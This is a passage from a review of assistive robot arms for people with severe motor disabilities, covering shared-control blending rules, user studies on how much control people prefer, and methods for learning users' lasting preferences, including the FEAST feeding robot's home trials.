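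This rule handles clear disagreement well but partial disagreement badly. If the user's command is (1, 0) and the model's is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and α is 0.97, so the arm moves along (0.61, 0.78) and the user's push has almost no effect. If the model is steering the arm towards the phone and she pushes towards the cup beside it, the software treats her push as agreement, and she has to pull the arm backwards to get control. Takeover avoids this because any push gives her full control of the arm.

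Under all three rules, the model has full control whenever the user isn't steering, so the arm keeps moving when she lets go, whereas EDAN stops. This is convenient when the model is right, but a user who needs to rest her hand can't pause the robot by letting go. If she opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the model can't reverse her choice for five seconds.

Fourteen able-bodied people tried the method in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam:

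| Who controlled the arm | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| User alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Angle-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The model was very helpful when combined with user control, though almost useless alone, and people had to steer for less than half of the time. In simulation, equal blending did no better than direct control. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this was because one task needed a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's, and equal and opposite commands cancel out at α = 0.5. Blending can even hinder a skilled user on an easy task. In a separate test, an expert closed a drawer in every attempt with direct control but in only 80% of attempts with equal blending.

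The researchers then took the system to the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia from a neck injury 20 years earlier. He had extensive experience with robot arms and used his shoulders to move large joysticks and buttons. In simulation, assistance raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his task times by 16.9%. On the real arm, he was 15.5% faster with assistance and equally successful.

He nevertheless ranked direct control first in both settings. On the real arm, he also rated its workload lowest, at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three kinds of assistance. Effort doesn't fully explain his preference, because in simulation he rated takeover as less work than direct control, at 25.0 compared with 39.2.

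Zhou and colleagues think his unusual skill may be the reason, and suggest that practice with the assistance might reduce his workload. He had not been trained to use it, and the researchers did not tell him which rule was active. When he pushed against the model, he couldn't know whether the arm would follow him, stand still or carry on almost as before.

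## How much control users want to keep

Engineers usually judge assistance by how much faster and easier it makes a task. The experienced robot arm user with quadriplegia who tested Zhou and colleagues' system at home ranked direct control first, even though he was faster with assistance on the real arm. Many other disabled people, though far from all, have made the same choice in experiments. The reason matters to designers because better software will win users over if they dislike the current software's mistakes, but may not if they value control for itself.

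### Less effort without more satisfaction

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an early study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, randomly split ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck into two groups. Both groups practised with a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The manual group commanded every movement and turn of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it. Participants in both groups collected six everyday objects from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor. Most could not pick up any of these objects without the robot or another person's help.

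*How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared manual and automatic control of an assistive robot in two groups of users. By the end, practice had made the manual group much faster, and the two groups took about the same time. The automatic group needed much less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied. The laboratory's summary, *Clinical Activities* (Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF), adds that automation still saved time at the lower shelf, where the gripper tended to hide the object from view.

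*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports higher average satisfaction in the manual group than in the other group. This is weak evidence that users prefer manual control, because the scores come from different people in two very small groups. The questionnaire also asked how the device affected the user's competence, adaptability and self-esteem. An arm that does the whole task may do less for a user's feeling of competence, even if she is glad to have it.

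In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) studied the same question for feeding robots, with people who have mobility impairments. Collier and colleagues report that participants in that study tended to prefer versions that took more effort but left them in greater control. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for a different point, that users tend to reject a highly automated robot if it makes more errors. Both points can be true, but they lead to different designs.

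### When joystick users want help

In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) had ten power-wheelchair users each try both kinds of control. They recruited the participants, none of whom had used a robot arm before, at the National Veteran Wheelchair Games in Portland, Oregon. The task was to prepare popcorn by filling a cup with kernels from a dispenser, pouring them into a jug, putting the cup back and placing the lid on the jug.

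In the automated round, the participant drove the arm towards a printed tag with a joystick until a circle appeared around the tag on a touchscreen. Tapping the circle started the automatic part. After one tap at the dispenser, the arm filled the cup, picked it up and poured. After a tap at the lid, the arm held the lid above the jug, and the participant then released it. In the next round, the participant did everything with the joystick, switching between four modes.

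| | With automation | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 15 min 40 s |
| Average number of mode switches | 17 | 165 |
| Picked up the lid at the first try | 90% | 30% |
| Placed the lid at the first try | 90% | 30% |
| Did not finish placing the lid | 0% | 20% |

The last row represents two people. One was too exhausted to continue, and the other gave up after several tries and tapped the screen. Participants also found the joystick significantly more mentally demanding but rated the two methods about equally usable.

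In a third round, participants used the joystick but could ask for help at any moment. A researcher stood in for the software, moving the arm with a game controller. Afterwards, seven of the ten said they preferred the joystick alone and three preferred the joystick with help on request. Nobody chose the tap-to-start automation, although it had been the fastest and most successful method.

The participants who preferred the joystick talked about independence and accomplishment. One explained that the robot's hand did the work, but "my hand is on the joystick". Others said they learn by doing and understood the arm better when they drove it themselves. All ten were still impressed by the arm moving on its own, and several wanted automation as a backup for when they were ill or got stuck.

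Seven people asked for help in the third round. Three had trouble seeing, because the arm blocked their view or they couldn't judge distances. One had tried many times and given up, one was tired, one had tangled the arm up in itself, and one wanted to avoid spilling kernels. The requests were spread across different steps, so a designer could not simply automate the hardest part. Two people gave single commands such as "up" or "rotate", while the other five handed over larger parts of the task, such as fetching the lid and putting it on the jug.

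Four of the seven also asked for information, such as whether the cup was centred over the jug. A light or sound to confirm that the gripper is lined up correctly could prevent a failed grasp without taking over any of the steering. The wording of an offer also matters. One participant answered, "I'm not a coward," when the researchers told him that he could say "robot takeover".

The study is seriously limited because the automated round always came first. Participants had already watched the arm do the task before they used the joystick. That probably improved their joystick results, so the table may understate how much automation helps. It may also have led them to rank the joystick higher, since they were doing for themselves what they had just seen a machine do.

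Most participants were also much less disabled than the people who own such arms. Their median score on a questionnaire about arm and hand function was 83 out of 128, compared with 5 for current owners. Seven needed little or no help to feed themselves, and eight could drink from a cup unaided. The participants were also attending a sports event, which attracts competitive people.

Participants in a later study with a similar robot were almost evenly split between preferring automation and preferring a joystick. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, 12 people new to robot arms did a drinking task and a longer popcorn task, usually twice with each kind of control. Automation cut the median workload from 40 to 23 out of 100 for drinking and from 50 to 25 for popcorn. Participants opened a cabinet door in 100% of attempts with automation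 but only 39% with the joystick. Six people preferred the automation, five preferred the joystick, and one liked both.

Those who chose automation liked not having to think through every step, especially when tired. One imagined wanting it to get a visiting friend a drink, once driving the arm was no longer a novelty. Those who chose the joystick valued its flexibility, and several wanted to "beat" the software's time. Participants again used automation first. The researchers had originally randomised the order within a single six-hour session, but the session exhausted the first five participants, so they split it in two and fixed the order to simplify training.

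### How much automation people ask for

Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, asked 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair in Düsseldorf how much control they wanted to keep. Twenty had limited arm and hand function, and three had none. The participants first used a Jaco arm to move objects from a shelf to a basket, controlling it with head movements, a joystick or buttons. The software suggested a direction of movement as an arrow in smart glasses, and the participant either drove the arm that way or called up another suggestion.

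The researchers then asked how much automation each person would like, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The most common answer was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

Participants had to imagine the robot they were rating, since they had tried neither full automation nor ordinary manual control at the fair, and 5 is an easy number to give when unsure. Their complaints are more informative. They often couldn't tell what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, and they wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. Some also wanted the option of manual control. Some of the apparent resistance to automation may come from not knowing what it will do next.

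The clearest preference for full automation comes from a study in which direct control hardly worked. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults worked in pairs to fetch food and drink with two simulated robots. With "assisted teleoperation", they drove the robot by looking at direction zones on a screen, selected objects by gaze, and chose between two actions by imagining a movement while an electrode cap read their brain signals. Muscle sensors let them cancel a choice by clenching their jaw. With "shared autonomy", they looked at a destination and the robot drove there. With "full automation", they chose a meal and a drink through brain signals alone, and the robot did the rest.

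| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time for the task | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which also had the lowest workload, but they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. In offline tests, the software identified the imagined movement correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Full automation relied entirely on imagined movement to choose the meal, which may be why it succeeded slightly less often than shared autonomy, although the difference was not significant. If people could have chosen the meal by gaze, full automation might have done best on every measure.

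The eye-tracking studies by Fischer-Janzen and colleagues also presented a highly automated robot, but without an alternative for comparison. The researchers showed 34 people a video in which a user looks at an object, such as a cup, and the robot arm carries out the matching task, though an experimenter actually started each movement. Fourteen of the viewers had severe motor disabilities, and the others were relatives, friends or medical professionals. Seventeen said that they, or the person they cared for, could use the system, three said no, and the rest didn't answer.

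Another 24 people, without motor impairments, tried the robot in person and were mostly satisfied. Their worries were about keeping control once the arm had started. Some didn't know whether looking away would stop it, and one feared triggering the wrong action by looking at the wrong object. So people can like a robot that does nearly everything, but these studies can't show whether they would have preferred to steer it themselves.

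### The sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an event the "sense of agency." In one leading theory, the comparator model, people compare the result they expected from an action with what happens, and a noticeable mismatch weakens the feeling. An assisted robot arm produces such a mismatch whenever it moves somewhere other than where the user pushed.

Collier and colleagues tested this with 24 people from a general participant pool, using the weighted average of user and software commands described in the previous section. Participants picked up a small can with α, the software's share, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The arm moved only while they used the joystick, even at α = 1. After each of these grasps, they rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Ratings fell as α rose. Grasps that took a longer path tended to get higher ratings,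 with a correlation of 0.52, but a low α leads to both, so this doesn't mean that longer paths make people feel in control.

The researchers suggest that software could monitor the user's sense of agency through the angle θ between her command and the arm's motion:

cos θ = (motion · U) / (|motion| × |U|)

In the earlier blending example, θ is the 35-degree angle between the woman's push and the arm's motion. If she had pushed straight towards the cup, θ would have been zero at any α. A high α therefore need not reduce her sense of agency much, provided the software moves the arm in the direction she is already pushing. Some grasps in the experiment had a high α, a nearly ideal path and a rating above neutral.

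The angle is at best a rough guide to how much control a user feels, because steering a robot gives little feeling of control if it keeps doing the wrong thing. Software that filters out a tremor moves the arm away from the user's literal command, but she may feel more in control as a result. Collier and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which more automation strengthened the sense of agency. In the kitchen study, Douglas and colleagues found no significant difference in sense of agency between any two of their three levels of autonomy, though shared autonomy scored slightly higher than full automation.

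People don't always reject assistance that weakens their sense of agency. In the second half of their experiment, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for α and told them that speed didn't matter. The average α was about 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, about 1 (full assistance) in 20%, and 0 (no assistance) in only 5%. The dial started at 0.5, which may have drawn participants to the middle, and they changed the setting during only a third of the trials. Still, they used full assistance far more often than no assistance. By contrast, when Gopinath and colleagues let people tune a robot arm's assistance, the participants chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after they had tried the best one.

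### Why people prefer control

There are four main explanations for why so many participants preferred to steer, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People value control for itself | They keep steering even when the automation is reliable and they know both methods well |
| The automation was poor | They switch to automation as it makes fewer mistakes |
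| The task was new | The joystick loses its appeal after weeks of the same chore |
| Participants were less disabled than the intended users | People with less movement or a slower input channel want more automation |

Poor automation can't fully explain why some users prefer to keep control. In the 2024 popcorn study, everyone completed every step with automation, yet nobody ranked it first. In the 2025 study, participants failed to place the lid in a third of the automated attempts and to open the microwave in a sixth, yet half of the participants preferred automation. This comparison is rough because the studies differed in their tasks, time limits and participants. Mistakes still mattered to some people in the 2025 study, who chose the joystick because the software sometimes couldn't find a path. Reliability seems necessary for people to accept automation, but not enough to make them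 prefer it.

Novelty probably explains some of the enthusiasm for the joystick. Trying to beat the software's time is fun for an afternoon, but less so for someone who uses the arm every day to get a drink of water. Kane Styler and colleagues cite interviews in which people who own robot arms favoured automation for repetitive or precise tasks but wanted to remain in control. The vision-guided arm study cites an experiment in which people came to prefer a robot that started tasks by itself once they were familiar with it. But practice also makes steering easier, as it did for the manual group in Florida. Over several months, a user might come to prefer automation for pouring water and the joystick for everything else.

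The evidence is mixed on whether people with more severe disabilities want more automation. One of the participants who made popcorn thought that a friend with a higher spinal injury might benefit more from it. An experienced user of a robotic arm told Bhattacharjee and colleagues that, under direct control, picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take 45 minutes. But automation did not make the participants in Florida more satisfied, even though they had very little arm function. Nearly all of Goldau and colleagues' participants had limited arm function or none, and they also rejected the highest levels of automation. Neither Goldau and colleagues nor the 2025 study reported whether the most disabled participants wanted more automation than the others.

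How much control users want to keep may depend more on the input channel than on the disability. Participants in Douglas and colleagues' study were healthy, but they were glad to hand over the work because their brain signals gave them such poor control. A person with a high spinal injury who drives well with her chin could reasonably want to steer, while someone with more arm movement but an unreliable switch might not. Nearly all the evidence that users prefer to keep control comes from people using a joystick, a trackball or something similar, so it may not apply to people who steer with puffs of breath.

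The remaining explanation is that people value control itself, which many seem to do, but only up to a point. This best explains why seven people chose a method that took nearly three times as long, and it is the reason they gave. It doesn't explain the even split in 2025, or the people who turned the dial all the way up. Participants in several studies seem to care most about deciding when the software acts and being able to stop it, and some are happy to give up steering if they can still do both. A sensible default for a joystick user is therefore direct control, with automation available in one tap under a label that doesn't suggest giving up control.

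A better test would be to lend an arm with both kinds of control to people with severe disabilities who use different input channels, then record for several months which kind of control they use for each task. Their choices at home would be better evidence than a ranking at the end of a two-hour session, when they may still be enjoying the challenge or be worn out. A later section describes home trials of feeding robots with variable levels of control.

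## How a robot learns a user's lasting preferences

A user shouldn't have to make the same choices at every meal, such as whether to steer the arm or let the robot do the work, how fast the arm moves, how close it comes and whether it talks. Software can learn these lasting preferences from comparisons, rankings, physical corrections or plain speech. Most of these methods come from laboratories where participants can answer questions with almost no effort. Answering is harder for a person who uses a switch or a straw, so the number of questions matters nearly as much as what the robot learns from them.

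### What there is to learn

Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, describe a robot that helps with eating, drinking and mouth wiping. They began by showing videos of it to 21 people who need help with meals and asking what they would need from such a robot. The answers contained 46 types of request. For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), six disabled people imagined a restaurant meal with a robot and described the scenes aloud for an image generator to draw. Between them, the two studies show how much users differ:

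| Setting | One user | Another user |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | As fast as possible until just before the head | Slow, because of a breathing tube in the neck |
| Distance | Food just outside the mouth, so the user leans forward | Food inside the mouth, because the user can't lean |
| Order of bites | Alternate chicken and hash browns | Apple after every two chicken nuggets |
| Signal of readiness | An open mouth | A mouth held open for five seconds, so that talking doesn't set off the robot |
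| Notifications | A beep | Coloured lights that show what the robot is about to do |

Some of a user's lasting preferences are closer to needs than to tastes. Feeding someone too fast can make them choke, while offering bites in the wrong order is a nuisance.

### Scoring a behaviour

In the standard model, each behaviour has a few measurable features, and its value to the user is their weighted sum:

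value = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance + w₃ × notifications

The weights w describe what she cares about. When she compares two behaviours, the chance that she prefers A to B rises with the difference in value:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of A − value of B)))

This is the noisy-rational assumption from goal inference again, with weights in place of a goal.

Suppose a robot brings a woman her cup. She dislikes speed (weight −1), likes distance (2) and mildly likes being told what the robot is doing (0.5). Each feature is scored from 0 to 1. Behaviour A is slow (0.2), keeps a medium distance (0.5) and announces every step (1), so its value is 1.3. Behaviour B is fast (1), distant (1) and silent (0), so its value is 1.0. She will pick A about 57% of the time. If B came close to her instead (distance 0), its value would drop to −1 and she would pick A 91% of the time.

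The software starts with a wide range of possible weights for her, and each answer makes the weights that predicted it more probable.

### Choosing which question to ask

A random pair of behaviours often teaches the software little. In active learning, the software picks the question with the highest expected information:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the weights were known)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, in bits. The first term favours questions whose answers the software can't predict. The second penalises questions that the user would find hard to answer consistently.

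Suppose the software has narrowed the possible explanations down to two that are equally likely. The woman cares either only about speed, with a weight of −2, or only about distance, with a weight of 2.

| Question | Picks the first option if she minds speed | Picks the first option if she wants distance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and near, or fast and far? | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
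| Slow and far, or fast and near? | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Two almost identical movements | 50% | 50% | 0 |

One answer to the top question makes the matching explanation 88% likely, and a second identical answer raises that to 98%. She would find the middle question just as easy, but her answer would give the software no new information.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) showed that an earlier rule for selecting questions often produced pairs people could hardly tell apart, while its own rule gave easier questions and faster learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) includes a condition for when the robot should stop asking questions. That condition should depend on the person, since a question that is easy to answer with a mouse may not be worth asking someone who is tired and using a sip-and-puff straw. Asking for more than a simple choice, such as a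 grade from poor to excellent, can speed up learning, but *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that it also takes more mental effort.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aim the robot's questions at whatever earlier teaching left unclear. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug may keep it well away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to a person. Their software keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate about the person and asks how close the mug should come to them. It also tells the user which feature to look at. In simulation, the learned behaviour after five targeted questions was 13% better than with the standard method. In a test with 12 young adults, both the targeted questions and this guidance helped, though one participant preferred to balance the features without being told where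 to look.

Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated movements, because running arbitrary ones on a real robot is unsafe. A filter could remove the dangerous options, but the software would then be trained only on acceptable behaviour and could overrate movements that people would reject. A user who can't move out of the way will therefore have to make most comparisons on a screen, where a fast approach to the face may look less alarming than it would feel.

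### Rankings that show progress

Choosing questions only for how much information they provide has another drawback, which *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains geometrically. The most informative questions compare options that the software currently scores as equal. Once its estimate of the user's preferences is nearly right, those options all lie at right angles to what she wants, so they are all mediocre, and the robot doesn't seem to improve as she keeps answering.

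An older optimiser, CMA-ES, avoids this by sampling behaviours around its current best guess and moving the guess towards the ones she ranks highest. The samples improve, but they tend to look alike, which makes them hard to rank. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many samples, sorts them into as many groups as there are options to show, and shows her the centre of each group. The options are then different enough to tell apart and still improve from round to round.

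In simulations with four or eight features, choosing questions purely for information recovered the user's weights more accurately. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG did better. With 32, it also prepared a question in about 5 milliseconds, while the pure information method took more than six seconds. Fourteen university students also taught a Jaco arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot to gesture. They ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), and the average ranks were 1.48 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.89 for CMA-ES and 0.63 for the pure information method.

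Visible progress could matter even more to someone who finds each answer tiring. But the students ranked three movements at a time by dragging boxes on a screen, which many people with severe motor disabilities can't do. Dennler and colleagues leave gaze trackers, sip-and-puff devices and voice commands to future work. Ranking may still suit these users, because they would spend much of the time watching the movements. Three nine-second handovers take 27 seconds to watch, and ranking them gives up to 2.6 bits of information, since there are six possible orders. Comparing two takes 18 seconds of watching and gives at most one bit. A user with a switch would need two selections to rank three movements, one for the best and one for the second best.

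### Teaching by hand

People can also teach a robot by pushing it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) observe that an ordinary robot arm gives way when someone pushes it and then returns to its old path. Their software treats the push as evidence about the weights. If a robot carries coffee too high above the table and the user presses the arm down, the software gives more weight to staying low and keeps the cup low for the rest of the movement. Because people rarely push in exactly the right direction, one version changes only the weight of the feature that best matches the push. In tests with a Jaco arm, participants preferred a robot that learned this way.

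Few people with severe motor disabilities could teach a robot by guiding its arm by hand. They would have to reach the arm and push it with some force, and a spasm that knocked it could register as a correction. Guiding the arm is tiring even for people who can do it. Merker and colleagues' participants, who taught a robot by answering questions, rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who had taught one by moving its arm rated it at 31.7.

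A user could instead demonstrate with a joystick, but participants in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) found it less convenient for precise orientation. Demonstrations with a lot of hesitation or repeated turning were also less likely to work when the robot replayed them. A user who has a tremor or has to switch modes would probably produce many such demonstrations. Her path may also reflect the interface more than her wishes. For example, participants in a study by Herlant and colleagues took a longer route to avoid slow mode switches.

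### What comparisons cost people with paralysis

If a robot's settings can combine in 18 ways, there are 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs to compare. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured what that means for the people who would use the robot. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a kitchen. They conveyed their preferences for its speed, distance and notifications in three ways, in varying order:

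| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free remarks | Commented on each phase of the task in speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs of configurations | Stopped at 30 min |

Participants completed about 41 comparisons before the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The free remarks ranged from 4 to 226 words, and participants rated them less burdensome than comparisons on every measure of workload.

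The advantage of remarks over the questionnaire is less clear. Remarks took two minutes longer, though participants found them less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher with remarks, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who was exhausted after finishing the comparisons. They argue that questionnaires don't scale because somebody has to write a new one for each skill the robot learns. That is a good reason to use remarks for a robot with dozens of skills, but they offer little advantage over a four-minute questionnaire for three settings.

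The comparison method was also a weak baseline. It doesn't assume that preferences follow a consistent order, so it asks about every pair. Active learning needs far fewer questions. At 44 seconds each, ten questions would take about seven minutes, close to the time for free remarks. Shankar and colleagues say that active learning is still too demanding for these users, but they didn't test it.

### From remarks to rules

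Remarks such as "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe" don't directly give the robot a setting. The software turns them into rules using four inputs: the user's background, the phases of the task, the settings it may change and the transcript of what the user said.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first goes through the task phase by phase. It sorts the remarks and background into the categories of a standard occupational therapy framework, such as the person's abilities, surroundings and habits. It then writes a default for each setting, with any exceptions and a reason. For the remark above, it might choose a medium distance by default and a large one when the robot approaches from the side, because that feels unsafe to the user. In early trials, going straight from remarks to rules produced serious logical errors.

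Next, the model turns each setting into a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the robot approaching the user's side?" The software repeats the whole process ten times, and a second model, GPT-5.1, scores the results on whether each question tests only one thing, the yes and no branches are distinct, and every branch ends in a valid setting. The software keeps the set of trees with the best score, but if none of the ten sets is perfect, it stops and flags them for human review. GPT-5.1 checks only the structure, so a perfectly formed tree can still contain the wrong preference.

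Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the trees and found no mistakes. Three occupational therapists rated the reasoning and the final rules, and judged that the rules matched what users had said without creating physical or practical risks. Their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 93% of cases for the reasoning and 90% for the rules, though this is a generous definition of agreement. Participants mostly approved of their own rules, but had no alternative set to compare them with.

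The therapists thought the robot should give fewer notifications as the user got used to it, which seems right. They also thought it should sometimes adjust its settings based on a diagnosis, before the user had commented. That could give her a better starting point, but it would again rely on an outsider's guess about what is good for her, so her first remark should be enough to override those settings.

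The study shows that people with paralysis can state preferences quickly and that software can turn them into orderly rules. It didn't test whether those rules produce better behaviour than a questionnaire would. Participants saw the robot only on film, with a person controlling its arm. All of them could speak or type, whereas someone with advanced ALS who spells out words by gaze might prefer the questionnaire.

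### Editing the robot's behaviour in plain language

FEAST lets users change the robot during the meal. Its skills are behaviour trees, readable structures of steps and conditions that determine what the robot does next. A request goes through five stages:

1. The user types or says what she wants, for example "Move to retract position after every bite".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the request into specific edits, such as a new step that withdraws the fork after each bite.
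3. The software checks that the edits have the right form and refer to steps and settings that exist. If they don't, the model gets up to three more tries.
4. The software then checks the edits against a list of permitted changes. The only steps a user can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture and a withdrawal from certain tested positions. New values must stay within fixed ranges, such as low, medium or high for speed.
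5. The model summarises for the user what has changed and what hasn't. In this example, it reported that it had added the step for the fork but not for drinks or wiping.

Users can also ask the system what its current settings are or why it did something. The fourth stage prevents misunderstandings from causing forbidden movements, and protective hardware adds another safeguard. But an edit can pass every check and still not be what the user meant.

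Users can also create their own signals. They name a gesture, describe it and record three to five examples of it, plus the same number of movements that should not count. The language model writes a small program to detect the gesture, and the software tunes the program's thresholds on the examples. Jenamani and colleagues tested this on eight gestures, including nods, blinks and raised eyebrows. Detectors with personal thresholds scored 0.90 on a measure that combines missed gestures and false alarms (1 is perfect), while those without personal thresholds scored 0.63. The people making the gestures were not disabled but wore restraints to imitate limited movement.

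FEAST's developers report that it covers 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier feeding robots. The comparison favours FEAST because the team designed it around those requests, while the earlier robots were built only for feeding. The ten missing types include gaze control, picking up finger food and keeping the meal warm. FEAST also can't learn preferences over time, so it changes only what the user tells it to change.

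### Six meals at home

In January 2025, the team took FEAST to the homes of Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury in the neck. Over five days, each used it to eat three test meals: one with nothing else going on, one in front of the television and one with other people. Both are community researchers (disabled people who help design and test a system as members of the research team) and co-authored the paper.

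Whitneck wanted to press a button to end each sip but have the robot sense when a bite was over. The log of requests shows that the first one changed the setting for drinks, bites and wipes alike. Whitneck made three more requests and asked two questions about the current settings before a longer instruction that named each tool separately worked. Without the summaries, Whitneck might not have noticed that the robot had made the wrong change.

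Howe wanted to remove the confirmation pages from his screen. The system rejected his first request. It received his second as "Top show continue confirmation pages", probably because speech recognition had dropped the "s" from "Stop", and turned the pages on. His third attempt worked. A current language model would probably handle many such requests on the first try, but it could still receive a garbled transcript from a user whose speech is hard to recognise.

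The limits on the robot's settings also caused problems. The robot could not bring food close enough to Whitneck until the researchers lowered the minimum distance from 7 cm to 6 cm. At the meal with other people, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself, but kept watching the countdown while trying to talk. Whitneck planned to choose a much longer wait in future, but 100 seconds is the maximum in the published range. The robot also had only one dipping setting, so Whitneck had to change it between bites to get more ranch dressing on the potatoes than on the chicken.

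Still, both users ate until they were full or had cleared their plates. They rated the workload low, averaging 22 and 7 out of 100, and said they had more control over their meals than with a human caregiver. The robot picked up food successfully in 89% of attempts and delivered it in 93%. The researchers had to step in 18 times, mostly because of hardware and web page faults, and answered 20 questions.

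Whitneck and Howe had worked with the team since 2022, so they knew better than most people what to ask for. An occupational therapist new to the system later invented ten scenarios and preferred the personalised robot in all of them. When the therapist asked the robot to hold the wiper 3 cm from the face, it refused because that distance was outside the safety limits, but it accepted a request to come as close as possible. The test suggests that a newcomer can learn to phrase requests, though the therapist was only imagining a disabled user's needs.

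### Preferences that conflict, depend on context or change

A weighted sum can't represent every preference. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. She could rank all four combinations consistently, with fast and silent at the bottom, so their term for this, "intransitive", isn't quite right. The weighted sum fails because it scores speed and silence separately. Adding a feature for "fast and silent" would fix it, as would a rule such as "if moving fast, announce it".

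Truly intransitive preferences form a cycle. Suppose robot A is fast and chatty, B is in between, and C is slow and quiet. When the user compares A with B, she barely notices the difference in speed and picks B because it is quieter. She picks C over B for the same reason. But when she compares A with C, the difference in speed is obvious and she picks A. If each robot has a single score, no set of scores can match all three choices. Software that assumes such scores exist will treat the conflict as noise and rate the three robots about equally, which does little harm if she finds all of them acceptable.

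More often, a user's preferences depend on context. One participant in the FEAST interviews wanted the robot to choose the bites when eating with other people. A participant in the restaurant study imagined pressing buttons when feeling good but needing help to choose when tired. Software that averages over these situations may suit none of them. A user could save a set of preferences for each situation, as an earlier feeding robot by Nanavati and colleagues allows, but FEAST needs a researcher to reload old settings. Whitneck suggested describing the surroundings and letting the system propose a starting point, so that she would not have to repeat every request.

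Preferences also shift as a disease progresses. "So you might want to keep updating the robot," one person told Jenamani and colleagues. The standard model makes this harder because it gives an answer from last year the same weight as one from today. Software could instead reduce the weight of each answer by 10% a month, so that after a year it has 28% of its original weight. But the software would then have to keep asking about preferences that haven't changed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) lists keeping a reliable model of a constantly changing user among the open technical problems.

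Preferences are easier to update when the user can say that something has changed. The robot in *CarryOn* (2026) stores preferences from one conversation, uses them after a restart when someone says only "Make me a sandwich", and revises them if the person announces a new diet. Nobody has tested it with disabled users. A person with ALS may also lose her speech just as her needs start to change faster. She should therefore be able to revise important settings, such as speed and distance, with a single switch, and should set up the switch while she can still easily explain what she wants.

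### When a carer answers

Carers can do some of the teaching. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists and relatives, taught tasks to a pair of Jaco arms over three visits. For dementia care, *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a system in which carers choose the content of a robot's mental exercises. Letting carers choose may be the best option when a person can no longer judge for herself, but most people with severe motor disabilities can still judge for themselves.

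Some users would still welcome a carer's help. A participant in the restaurant study thought an aide could correct the robot's mistakes or explain the user's instructions to it, since an aide knows the user's wishes and past choices better than the robot. This is most useful when software has trouble recognising the user's speech. But a carer may also want the meal to finish sooner or the robot to be quiet, and may put those wishes ahead of the user's without noticing. Carers could join the FEAST interviews, so some of the 46 types of request may partly reflect what carers wanted.

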